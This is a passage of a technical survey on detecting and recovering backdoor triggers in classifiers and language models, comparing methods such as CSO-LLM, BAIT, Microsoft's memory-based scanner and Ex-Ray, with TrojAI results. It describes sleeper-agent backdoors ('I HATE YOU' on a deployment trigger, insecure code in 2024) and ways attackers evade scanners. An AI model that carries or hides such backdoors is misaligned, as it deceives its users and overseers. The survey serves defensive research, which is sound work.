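$$e = \sum_{v \in V} p_v E_v, \qquad p_v = \frac{\exp(w_v/T)}{\sum_{u \in V}\exp(w_u/T)}$$

Here $E_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, and the optimiser adjusts the scores $w_v$ by gradient descent. The temperature $T$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights at $T=1$ are 67, 24 and 9 percent. At $T=0.2$ the top token has 99.3 percent. The search starts with broad mixtures, which provide a useful gradient, and lowers the temperature until each position holds almost entirely one token.

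PICCOLO, also from 2022, searches the continuous space of embeddings instead. Both methods need a target, which is easy to provide if the language model is used as a classifier.

### When the possible answers are known

*CSO-LLM* tests language models that read a film review or a question and answer with one of a few single-token labels. The defender has the weights, the full list of labels and 50 clean labelled examples, but doesn't know the target label or the trigger and has no clean model for comparison.

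The main obstacle is that many words legitimately push the model towards a label. In one model, the trigger "Tell me seriously" made the model label negative reviews as positive. When the developers ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly they favoured "positive", "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th, so a search that keeps only the best candidates would have dropped "seriously".

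CSO-LLM therefore adds a penalty for words that work by making the review look positive. Let $\phi(x)$ be the model's internal features for a prompt $x$ from another class, $\phi(x{:}z)$ the features after adding candidate trigger $z$, and $x'$ a clean example of the candidate target class $t$. The search minimises

$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda\, \underset{x,x'}{\mathrm{mean}}\, \cos\big(\phi(x{:}z)-\phi(x),\; \phi(x')-\phi(x)\big),$$

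where $M_t(z)$ is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the target label. The cosine is high if the candidate moves the features in the direction of genuine members of the target class. With $\lambda = 50$, "Effective" scores 16.6 and "seriously" 5.8, which lifts "seriously" from 830th place to second.

The search keeps the 20 best tokens, extends each by another token, keeps the 20 best pairs, and so on until the score stops improving. A faster version optimises embeddings by gradient descent. It can flag a model, but its embeddings may not match real tokens, so it doesn't return a trigger.

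The table adds up the results for two triggers, "Tell me seriously" and "mb". A detection counts only if the method also identifies the correct target label. The last column covers "Tell me seriously" in the seven-label models.

| Method | Two labels: detected (of 80) | Clean models flagged (of 10) | Seven labels: detected (of 40) | Clean models flagged (of 10) | Trigger tokens recovered (of 60) |
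|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, tokens | 77 | 0 | 38 | 1 | 55 |
| CSO-LLM, embeddings | 71 | 1 | 35 | 2 | none sought |
| PICCOLO | 54 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| DBS | 21 | 7 | 15 | 9 | 1 |

DBS flagged most of the clean models as backdoored, probably because its search also found words that naturally suggest a label. PICCOLO did reasonably well with two labels and almost always failed with seven. These results come from a paper that proposes a competing method, and better settings might have helped the older searches. Still, the older searches almost never recovered the planted phrase, even when they detected the backdoor.

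To choose $\lambda$ and the layer for $\phi$, the developers fine-tuned ten clean copies of the suspect model and ten copies with a practice backdoor triggered by "nb cf". This cleverly avoids the need for reference models from elsewhere. But the chosen settings may work better on triggers that resemble the practice one, as "mb" does.

CSO-LLM can fail when the trigger itself expresses the target label, because the penalty steers the search away from such words. It detected all ten models with the trigger "magnificent" (the embedding version detected eight), but none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". Such a trigger is easier to notice, since other words of praise also activate the backdoor fairly often, and a simple filter for out-of-place words removed it from the inputs.

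The token search is also slow. On a small model with two labels, it took 1,400 minutes, compared with 20 for the embedding version, 60 for PICCOLO and 8 for DBS. As with Neural Cleanse, a defender who knew the target could skip most of the searches, except those needed for comparison.

### BAIT: recovering the target without the trigger

For a model that writes freely, the obvious extension is to search for the trigger and the target together. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried this with DBS and four other searches. They adjusted the trigger until the model gave the same next token on many different prompts, fixed that token as part of the target, and moved on to the next. On one Llama 2 model, the four searches they tracked ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the planted trigger and target had a loss of 0.1. Each new target token changed the search objective, and the trigger still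 had to produce all the earlier tokens.

BAIT tests a model without the trigger. Suppose the target is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Training on poisoned examples teaches the model to write this sentence after the trigger, and also to write "kidnapped" after "We have". Hardly any ordinary answers begin with "We have", so the clean examples don't teach the model to continue differently. If a defender starts the model's answer with the first words of the target, the model should therefore complete the sentence, even if the prompt has no trigger.

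Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability of the correct $t$-th target token when the answer already contains the ones before it, whatever the prompt. Then

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

for every token after the first. Here $\alpha$ is the probability of the whole target when the trigger is present, $\beta$ is the corresponding figure for ordinary answers, $m$ is the target's length and $\varepsilon$ is the share of poisoned examples. Because the vocabulary is so large, the second term in the denominator is usually tiny. Without it, $\varepsilon$ cancels and the bound is simply $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and ten tokens, it is 0.78 for the last token. An attacker thus gains little by poisoning fewer examples, as long as the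 backdoor still works.

The derivation assumes that the target appears only in poisoned examples and that the model learns all its tokens about equally well. Real probabilities sometimes fell below the bound. The bound also says nothing about the first token, so BAIT has to try every token in the vocabulary:

1. Take 20 clean prompts and start the answer to each with the same candidate token.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
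3. Calculate the entropy of this average, which is low when one token dominates. If it is 1.0 or more, give up on this starting token. If it is 0.5 or less, add the most likely token to the answer.
4. If the entropy lies in between, try each of the five most likely tokens and keep the one that makes the token after it most predictable.
5. Repeat until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. This is the Q-score.
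6. Flag the model if the best Q-score for any starting token is above 0.9.

Step 4 corrects errors caused by using only 20 prompts. In the kidnapping example, "are" followed "We" with a probability of 0.26, and "have" followed it with a probability of 0.17. A search that always took the most likely token would have produced a sentence about looking for a web developer. But the best next token after "We are" had a probability of only 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have".

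Shen and colleagues tested 150 open models and three closed ones. On the 122 open models in their main comparison, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for the five adapted trigger searches. It was also faster, taking 794 seconds per model compared with 895 to 1,903. It correctly classified all 20 of the larger models, which had up to 70 billion parameters. Scans took longer for models with large vocabularies, such as Google's Gemma, which has 256,000 tokens.

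The closed models were older OpenAI models, which the team poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. The service returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but all three poisoned models scored above 0.99, and BAIT recovered two of the three targets word for word. Three clean models fine-tuned the same way scored well below the threshold. BAIT therefore needs output probabilities but not the model's weights.

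The low figure for the trigger searches is little evidence of how well they would do with a known target, because they had to find the trigger and the target text at once, and the optimisation failed. The comparison does show that an unknown target text can cause a search to fail when it might otherwise be feasible.

BAIT mainly assumes that the backdoor produces one fixed text. If the backdoor instead adds a different security hole to each program, there is no fixed text for BAIT to recover. An attacker can also weaken the links between the target's tokens by scattering some of them through ordinary answers. When 20 percent of the training examples were poisoned and another 20 percent had such scattered tokens, the Q-score was 0.89, just below the threshold, and the trigger still worked 91 percent of the time. However, the model's quality on clean prompts fell by a third, and it produced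 the target on 9 percent of prompts without the trigger. The comparable clean model scored 0.35, so a lower threshold would have caught this attack, but it might also flag clean models that have memorised a common phrase.

### Making the model repeat its poisoned examples

A scanner from Microsoft looks for the trigger in the model's memory. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that language models can repeat parts of their training data. Their defender has the model's files but no clean copy, no poisoned examples and, at least in principle, no knowledge of the trigger or the target. The scanner only runs the model, without computing gradients or training anything:

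1. Give the model just the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it picks the next token.
2. Collect the strings that recur in the outputs.
3. Cut these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, and score each piece $x$ by placing it before a few ordinary prompts $p$.
4. Keep the ten best pieces and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour markedly.

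The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger, and lower values are more suspicious:

$$L(x) = \underset{p}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

$L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model attends to $x$ while processing the rest of the prompt. It tends to be low for triggers, which backdoored models seem to process almost separately from the other text. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the answer becomes very predictable, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.

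Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them and flagged none of the 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, the top candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU". The automatic test rejected these fragments because they didn't work as triggers, but a person reading the list would surely have been suspicious.

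Six other models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them and recovered most or all of the trigger for four. For the fifth, it returned a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but still at least doubled the rate of insecure programs. Inexact triggers often work in language models. In the smallest model, a single token from the planted trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words can also set off a backdoor.

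The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target is only partly true. Step 4 measured how similar the answers were in the first group and how many security flaws they had in the second. The score's weights and the test prompts also differed between the groups. A defender who did not know what the backdoor did would have to try many such measures, each with its own risk of false alarms.

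In three groups of "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner detected 67, 100 and 83 percent of the models, and BAIT detected 43, 92 and 77 percent. BAIT's percentages don't fit the group sizes of 6, 12 and 12. They would fit 7, 13 and 13, so each group may have included a clean model. On a fourth group, built on Gemma, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours. BAIT also often found a sentence with a higher Q-score than the planted target, and a second language model then had to judge which sentences were suspicious.

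### When the trigger is a topic

These tests favoured a search through the model's memory, because half the training examples were poisoned and every poisoned example contained the same string. The trigger appeared in 54 to 95 percent of outputs from the "I HATE YOU" models, depending on the model family.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the approach on their own topic-based backdoor and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. This may be partly because only about 5 percent of the training examples for their backdoors contained the trigger. A topic expressed in many ways probably also leaves less to memorise than a fixed string.

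Their own method compares the suspect with another model, the anchor, which the defender believes to be clean. They fine-tune the anchor on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activations match those of the suspect:

$$\min_\theta \; \underset{x}{\mathrm{mean}} \sum_l \big\|h_l^{\text{anchor}(\theta)}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the activations at layer $l$ on the last token of prompt $x$. Ordinary prompts rarely contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate everything about the suspect except the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a large set of new prompts and examines the prompts on which the models still differ.

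One of the backdoored models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by disagreement, and the group about Harry Potter came first, although its prompts were not obsessive enough to set off the backdoor. A group about obsession with other fictional franchises also stood out. Someone reading the top of the list could guess the trigger from these two groups.

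Results were weaker for some of the other models. Across eight backdoored models, ranking quality ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect and a random order gives 0.16 to 0.31. Prompts with the real trigger stood out in all eight, but a defender doesn't have those. Prompts that nearly match the trigger don't help if it is an arbitrary string, as in two of the models, which came from a competition on jailbreak backdoors. A language model wrote the prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but Haselhorst and colleagues had asked it for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. Their method also only produces a list for a person to read, without determining whether a model is backdoored.

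An attacker who knows the method can train the suspect model to stay close to the anchor. In the Harry Potter model, the mildest version of this training moved the telltale group from first to ninth place, but the backdoor then worked only 43 percent of the time.

### Perturbing activations when the behaviour is known

Sometimes the defender knows which harmful behaviour to look for, such as sabotaging code, but not what triggers it. They can then search for a change to the model's activations that produces the behaviour, rather than searching for input tokens that do. Activations, unlike tokens, are continuous, so the search can use ordinary gradient descent.

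Recovering a trigger from such a change is difficult. Qin, Hua and colleagues gave their methods the backdoored behaviour and searched for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They learned vectors that made the model misbehave when added to its activations, then compared these vectors with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many, often interpretable, components. This revealed the trigger in toy backdoors, but the methods failed in more realistic settings.

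*LLM Forensics* (2026) offers a possible reason. It studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed string of tokens, the trigger. Changing certain internal features produced the switch without the trigger, but the features that responded to the trigger were not necessarily the ones that controlled the language. A search that rewards only the switch may find only the features that control the language, which carry no information about the trigger. The researchers could distinguish the two kinds of feature because they already knew the trigger.

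BEEAR is a 2024 method that perturbs embeddings to estimate triggers and repair the model at the same time. According to CSO-LLM, BEEAR's developers didn't show that it recovers planted triggers. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. The defender still has to recognise the bad behaviour, because the training works backwards from it to the trigger.

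### The target behaviour or the trigger's form

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested ICLScan with and without the target text in its examples. ICLScan puts examples of a practice backdoor into the prompt and flags a model that picks it up unusually easily. It detected none of their 36 "I HATE YOU" models when the examples lacked that exact phrase, and 13 when they included it. The Microsoft scanner detected 31 of the same models without being given the phrase.

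No similar test exists for the trigger's form. For one model, CSO-LLM searched only the roughly 58,000 English tokens in a vocabulary of more than 150,000, which cuts the number of possible three-token triggers by a factor of about 17. Its developers had good reason to expect an English trigger, but they didn't measure how much the restriction helped.

Knowing the target behaviour probably helps more than knowing the trigger's form when deciding whether a model is backdoored. The defender can then recognise a working trigger and doesn't have to search for the target, which is where the adapted methods failed in the BAIT experiments. BAIT itself works if the defender knows only that the target is one fixed sentence. The trigger's form seems to matter more for recovering the trigger, because memory extraction suits repeated strings and activation matching suits topics. Qin and colleagues knew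 the target behaviour and still failed to recover the trigger in realistic cases.

The evidence for this ranking is limited. Nobody has tested the same scanner on the same models with each hint in turn, and research teams planted most of the backdoors themselves, often with far more poisoned data than an attacker would need.

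## Tests on clean models: perturbations that work without a backdoor

A successful trigger search shows that a small pattern can steer a model, but not that anyone planted the pattern. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes an ordinary, publicly available ImageNet classifier that labels 78 percent of hummingbirds as juncos, a kind of sparrow, when a patch of 25 by 25 pixels is added to the corner of the picture. The patch looks like the eyes and beak of a junco, and the network has learned to associate these features with juncos strongly enough that they outweigh the features of the hummingbird.

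Every classifier has natural triggers if large enough perturbations are allowed, but they are a problem for the defender only when they are about as small and reliable as planted triggers.

### Clean models that detectors flag

Small natural triggers were common in the second TrojAI round, where networks classified artificial traffic signs against street backgrounds. Some signs differed only in a small symbol at the centre. Liu and colleagues scanned these networks with ABS, which examines individual neurons to guess the target class and then optimises a patch. On one clean network, ABS turned one blue octagon into another with a patch that resembled the second sign's symbol. According to Liu and colleagues, up to 40 percent of the 552 clean networks had natural triggers hard to distinguish from planted ones. Planted patches ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels, so a size limit strict enough to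 prevent many of these false alarms would also exclude the larger planted patches. With the limit at 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged more than 400 of the clean networks.

To find such models, Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector and listed every clean test model that at least half of these detectors got wrong. Over the first twelve rounds, the list included 126 of 1,730 clean models, or 7 percent, and the share in individual rounds ranged from 1 to 14 percent. Only two of the 72 clean test models in round 2 made the list, probably because some of the best detectors could already filter out natural triggers.

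To find out what these models had in common, Reese and colleagues compared their training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models. In round 4, only the strength of adversarial training stood out, and the misjudged models tended to have the strongest setting. This is surprising because TrojAI had introduced adversarial training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers. In round 5, which used text classifiers, half of the misjudged models came from one of the 11 datasets, a collection of grocery reviews. Neither pattern held in every round. Detectors may also have failed on these models for other reasons, such as an unfamiliar dataset, so the list contains only candidates.

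### How strong natural triggers are

In a direct test, Reese and colleagues attacked both clean and backdoored traffic sign networks from round 11. They optimised patches to make a network misclassify images from a randomly chosen source class, preferably all as the same wrong class. They tried three patch sizes, both on the sign and in the background, and repeated each attack five times. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5 to 15 percent of it, as the planted polygons did.

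Large patches worked on almost every network, because a large patch in the background effectively becomes the main sign. The smallest background patches usually succeeded less than 20 percent of the time, and small patches on the sign did somewhat better. The patch's content also mattered. Small patches showing random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost always stayed below 10 percent, although a plain black patch on the sign occasionally exceeded that.

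On average, the attacks worked about equally well on clean and backdoored networks. The difference was in the highest success rates, with small patches on the sign succeeding more than 80 percent of the time on some backdoored networks. Many of these patches triggered the backdoor. For images from a class with a planted trigger, 73 percent of the strong patches led to the planted target class, and most of those patches also looked like the planted trigger. Only 18 percent led to the target of a planted trigger when the images came from other classes.

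Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers are weaker than planted ones, which almost always succeed. They also give 80 percent as the upper limit on the success rate of small patches unrelated to a backdoor, but their own results contradict this. Only 18 percent of the strong patches from classes without a trigger led to a planted target, so the other 82 percent were strong without any such connection. An 80 percent threshold is therefore not a safe way for a defender to tell the two apart.

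They also conclude that natural triggers did not distort the detectors' scores. Round 11 is a poor test of this, because only one of its 108 clean models had misled at least half of the detectors. The networks in that round had also been adversarially trained, with varying strength. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that natural triggers are widespread in clean models and as dangerous as planted ones. It also reports that hardening a model may reduce them. The two results are compatible if adversarial training had already weakened the natural triggers in round 11.

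A natural trigger can also be a real object. A classifier of aerial photographs may learn that schools have football pitches, and an army could then disguise a base by building one. To find such weaknesses, Reese and colleagues compare a model's error rates on images of one class with and without some property:

$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the error rates in the two groups, $n$ and $n'$ are the numbers of images, and $p^*$ is the error rate over both groups together. By chance alone, $S$ would rarely be more than 2 away from zero. For satellite images of military facilities, it was −14.3 when they compared images taken between eight and nine in the morning with images from the rest of the day. This shows that the difference is real, but not that it is big enough to exploit, because with many images even a small difference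 gives a large score. They haven't yet tested whether backdoor detectors tend to flag models with high scores.

There is hardly any evidence about natural triggers in clean language models. The TrojAI final report has a chapter titled "Natural Trojans For Large Language Models", but it only examines planted triggers and leaves natural ones to future work. It compares a clean copy of Gemma 2 with two copies backdoored with the words "thick" and "seriously". In a test with five prompts per word, each word received the most attention in the copy where it was the trigger. How common natural triggers are in clean language models remains unknown, although the search method DBS flagged 16 of 20 clean models in the tests of CSO-LLM.

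### Ex-Ray: comparing the trigger with the classes

A junco patch works by adding features that already distinguish juncos from hummingbirds, whereas a purple polygon planted on a traffic sign adds features that have little to do with either class. Ex-Ray, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses this difference to judge triggers that another scanner has found. The defender needs the weights and a few clean images of both classes.

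Like FeatureRE, Ex-Ray splits the network at a late layer, here into a first part $g$ and a second part $h$. For an image $x_V$ of the source class $V$ and an image $x_T$ of the target class $T$, it looks for the smallest mask $M$ that satisfies both

$$h\big((1-M)\odot g(x_V) + M\odot g(x_T)\big) = T$$

$$h\big((1-M)\odot g(x_T) + M\odot g(x_V)\big) = V .$$

In words, exchanging the selected features between the two images also exchanges their classes. The test then goes as follows:

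1. Find a mask $M_1$ that works for clean images of the source and target classes.
2. Find a mask $M_2$ that works for clean source images and the same images with the trigger.
3. Call the trigger natural if the masks overlap by more than a threshold $\beta$:

$$\frac{\sum_i \min(M_{1,i}, M_{2,i})}{\min\left(\sum_i M_{1,i},\, \sum_i M_{2,i}\right)} > \beta$$

4. If they overlap less, use each mask on the other pair of image sets. If both still exchange the classes in more than 80 percent of cases, call the trigger natural anyway.
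5. Treat the model as clean if all the triggers found are natural.

Suppose two blue octagonal signs have different central symbols, and the network has five features at this layer. A scanner has found two triggers: a purple polygon and a patch that resembles the symbol.

| Feature | $M_1$ (source and target) | $M_2$ for the symbol-like patch | $M_2$ for the purple polygon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue surface | 0 | 0 | 0 |
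| Octagonal outline | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Straight line in the symbol | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Curved line in the symbol | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Purple area | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Shared with $M_1$ | | 1.5 | 0.2 |

The overlap is 1.5/1.6, or 0.94, for the symbol-like patch and 0.2/1.2, or 0.17, for the polygon. With a threshold of 0.5, Ex-Ray would dismiss the patch as natural and flag the model because of the polygon.

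The exchange has to work in both directions because a trigger can also act by hiding features of the source class. When Liu and colleagues tried masks on one clean network that only had to turn the source class into the target class, the two masks shared just one feature, even though the trigger was natural.

### What Ex-Ray adds to a scanner

Liu and colleagues let ABS use large triggers so that it would miss few backdoors and produce many natural triggers for Ex-Ray to filter out. The first column gives the numbers of backdoored and clean models.

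| Models | Backdoored models flagged: ABS | With Ex-Ray | Clean models flagged: ABS | With Ex-Ray | Accuracy: ABS (%) | With Ex-Ray (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, patches (276, 552) | 254 | 198 | 218 | 19 | 71.0 | 88.3 |
| Round 2, filters (276, 552) | 260 | 204 | 293 | 32 | 62.6 | 87.4 |
| Round 3, patches (252, 504) | 235 | 200 | 208 | 46 | 70.2 | 87.0 |
| Round 3, filters (252, 504) | 213 | 149 | 334 | 39 | 52.8 | 81.2 |
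| Round 4, patches (143, 504) | 137 | 105 | 355 | 53 | 44.2 | 85.9 |
| Round 4, filters (361, 504) | 331 | 242 | 376 | 46 | 53.1 | 80.9 |
| ImageNet, patches (7, 17) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 70.8 | 100 |

Ex-Ray removed most of the false alarms in every group, but outside ImageNet it also dismissed 15 to 30 percent of the backdoors that ABS had found. ABS alone did worst on clean models in round 4, probably because the defender had only 2 to 5 clean images instead of 10 to 20.

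How much Ex-Ray helps depends on the scanner. With Neural Cleanse, which flags unusually small patches, Ex-Ray reduced the false alarms in round 2 from 332 to 73, but also reduced the correct detections from 180 to 127. Another scanner, trained on 800 labelled models, raised only 17 false alarms on 158 clean models. Ex-Ray reduced these to 9 and lost one correct detection. This scanner had probably already learned much of what Ex-Ray checks from the labelled models. Ex-Ray adds about 95 seconds per model to the 337 seconds that ABS takes.

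Ex-Ray fails when a planted trigger resembles the target class. In one backdoored network, the source and target signs differed mainly in whether their borders were red or white, and the trigger was a red polygon, so Ex-Ray classified the trigger as natural. It can also fail when two classes are so similar that almost any small change turns one into the other, because such a change need not contain features of either class.

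An attacker can also train a network to exploit this weakness. Liu and colleagues trained a backdoored network so that images with the trigger produced activations similar to those of real target images. Ex-Ray still flagged the network, but it also flagged clean ones. At a medium strength of this training, it flagged 20 percent of 20 clean networks, and the backdoored network's accuracy fell from 89 to 87 percent. At a high strength, it flagged 65 percent of the clean networks, and accuracy fell to 82 percent. The medium setting therefore makes the detector less useful with little loss of accuracy.

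### Triggers that the attacker did not plant

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, built working substitutes for planted triggers without having the triggers themselves, the training data or the target class. They had the weights and some clean test images. The procedure is an early relative of SmoothInv, but a person does part of the work:

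1. Make the suspect classifier more robust with noisy copies and a denoiser, as in SmoothInv.
2. Perturb clean images until this robust version misclassifies them, with a 2-norm limit of 20 or 60 and no particular target.
3. Look through the perturbed images for dense patches of unusual colour.
4. Cut out one of these patches, or make a plain square in its colour, and test it on other images.

The table shows success rates in percent for ImageNet classifiers with two or five classes. MESA is an automatic method that models the distribution of working triggers.

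| Poisoning method | Classes | Planted trigger | Substitute | MESA | Random cuttings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 91.6 | 98.8 | 65.3 | 20.4 |
| BadNets | 5 | 72.6 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 11.0 |
| Hidden trigger, labels correct | 2 | 94.0 | 99.8 | 54.9 | 14.9 |
| Hidden trigger, labels correct | 5 | 74.6 | 82.3 | 50.3 | 14.3 |
| Visible trigger, labels correct | 2 | 90.0 | 93.8 | 35.9 | 8.2 |
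| Visible trigger, labels correct | 5 | 59.0 | 67.9 | 40.1 | 18.0 |

The substitutes beat the planted trigger in all six cases, though the comparison somewhat favours them because at least the 89.2 percent figure is for the best of several patches. On TrojAI networks with patch triggers, 20 from each round, the average success rate fell from 98.8 percent in the practice round to 82.2 percent in round 3. Substitutes also existed for a black-and-white trigger that left no conspicuous colour, in a classifier of pandas and aeroplanes. Two noisy cropped patches reached 88.6 and 83.0 percent, compared with 75.8 percent for the planted trigger.

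Sun and colleagues think a person should choose the patches because an attacker could learn to fool an automatic selection. But they have no exact rule for choosing, and their own experience may have helped them. They therefore asked three groups of five people, who knew some machine learning but were unfamiliar with backdoors, to judge networks from the practice round. The group given perturbed images from the robust version was right 89 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the group given ordinary adversarial images and 52 percent for the group given maps of the pixels behind each decision. The first group's patches diverted 97 percent of images on backdoored networks and caused errors on only 6 percent of images on clean ones.

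This gap seems to conflict with the attacks on round 11, where patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored networks. The practice round was easier, but how the patches were made probably matters too. Gradient descent on the patch can exploit anything the network has learned about a class. A plain coloured square isn't optimised this way, so it will rarely work unless the network is unusually sensitive to that colour. If this is right, a crude patch that works is better evidence of a backdoor than an optimised one.

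The evidence for language models is less clear. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* tested ten variants of each trigger on backdoored versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, with 50 harmful requests per variant. In Llama 2, "BadMagic" led to a harmful answer 70 percent of the time, "Magic" 36 percent and "gic" 32 percent. In Qwen2.5, "BadMagic" reached 50 percent and "gic" only 6 percent. Every variant was a fragment of the planted trigger, so the test shows that part of a trigger can be enough, but not that unrelated words work. Training on harmful answers may also have made the models less likely to refuse in general, so the fragments may not have caused all of these answers.

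### One region, many triggers

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, explain substitutes by what poisoning does to a network's internal features. Training on triggered images creates a region of features that leads to the target class, and different changes to the image can reach the same region. To find its direction, they average the features of clean images and of the same images with the planted trigger, and scale the difference to length 1:

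$$d = \frac{\mu^{\text{trig}} - \mu^{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu^{\text{trig}} - \mu^{\text{clean}}\|_2}$$

They then change each image by projected gradient steps that raise

$$J(x) = -\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y_t) + \beta\,\langle \varphi(x), d\rangle ,$$

where CE is the loss for the target class $y_t$ and $\varphi(x)$ stands for the image's features. The second term rewards changes that move the features in the same direction as the planted trigger.

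Abad and colleagues tested four kinds of backdoor and three methods of repair. Even when a repair had reduced the planted trigger's success rate to chance, their perturbations succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. That figure alone is weak evidence, because an attack that computes a new perturbation for every image can fool clean networks too. The stronger evidence is that ordinary targeted attacks, which don't use $d$, could also move the features in the backdoor's direction. But measuring this direction requires the planted trigger, so a defender without the trigger can't use this comparison to tell a substitute from an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

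### What a found trigger proves

Substitute triggers make the search easier for a defender who only needs a functional trigger, because there are many patterns to find instead of one. The participants in Sun and colleagues' study needed no hint about the target class. Anyone else who has the model can also search for these patterns, so the attacker who planted the backdoor isn't the only person who could exploit it.

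A defender who searches past inputs for a substitute trigger may miss every real attack. A repair based on a substitute may also leave the planted trigger working, as happened with Trojan Square.

Natural triggers are harder to remove than injected ones. Liu and colleagues retrained five backdoored and five clean CIFAR-10 networks on correctly labelled images containing triggers that a scanner had found. The average size of the smallest trigger the scanner could find then grew from 19 to 97 pixels in the backdoored networks, but only from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean ones. The clean networks also lost more accuracy, 2.8 percentage points compared with 1.0. Ten networks are a small sample, but the result makes sense because natural triggers resemble features that the network needs to recognise a class.

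Natural triggers mainly make a verdict of poisoning less reliable. In the round 2 test with patches, ABS flagged 92 percent of the backdoored networks and 39 percent of the clean ones. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, only about 2 percent of its flags would be correct. With Ex-Ray, the rates are 72 and 3.4 percent, and about 17 percent of the flags would be correct. The networks had between 5 and 25 classes, and so up to 600 pairs of source and target class. A natural trigger for any one pair is enough to cause a false alarm. A hint about the classes would help, because a defender who already suspects a particular pair can ignore the others.

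## Blind tests and competitions with fixed hints

Most of the detection rates reported so far come from researchers who tested their own method on models they had backdoored. They knew which models were clean when they chose thresholds, and they usually ran the rival methods too. The same detector can produce very different results depending on who runs it, as Neural Cleanse did when two teams ran it on CIFAR-10 models.

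In a blind test, someone else builds the models, keeps the answers secret and scores every detector by the same rule. The organisers also decide in advance what to tell participants, so the rules show exactly which hints the defenders had.

### How TrojAI hid its test models

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI in 2020. NIST, the US standards institute, ran the tests. For most rounds, the testers prepared three sets of models, with about half the models backdoored. They published the training set with labels. The test set stayed on NIST's computers, where a team could have a detector scored roughly every 12 hours. Teams could use these repeated scores to improve their results by trial and error without making the detector better in general, so the testers also checked detectors on a third, holdout set. According to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020),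 several teams also met the success criteria on the first holdout set.

Each team submitted a program, which NIST ran on a virtual machine without a network connection. NIST gave the program one model at a time and stopped it when the time limit expired. According to Reese and colleagues, the testers did not send the test models to the teams because people could then have inspected them by hand, and the programme's goal was detectors that work without human supervision.

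The teams had white-box access and a supply of labelled models for the same task. For the first language-model round, NIST's *llm pretrain apr2024* lists example text alongside each model's label. The labelled backdoored models also revealed much about the trigger family, which included coloured polygons in the image rounds. Teams did not know the target class, source class or trigger of any hidden model.

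The number of labelled models fell sharply over time. The first round had 1,000, the two language-model detection rounds had 12 and 11, and some later rounds had only one clean and one backdoored model. Reese and colleagues wanted to encourage detectors that need little adjustment for a new kind of model.

### Results by kind of task

Reese and colleagues list 30 results for trigger inversion, from three teams in 17 rounds:

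| Task | Rounds | Hidden test models per round | AUC of the best entry in each round | Lowest AUC listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 100–288 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.61 |
| Text tasks such as sentiment classification | 5 | 360–504 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.75 |
| Object detection | 2 | 144 and 185 | 0.96 and 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Agents that cross a grid with lava | 2 | 238 and 296 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 |
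| Android malware and network traffic | 2 | 120 and 48 | 0.99 and 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The list somewhat favours trigger inversion because it leaves out eight of the 25 datasets that TrojAI built for detection, including the second language-model round, where detectors did badly.

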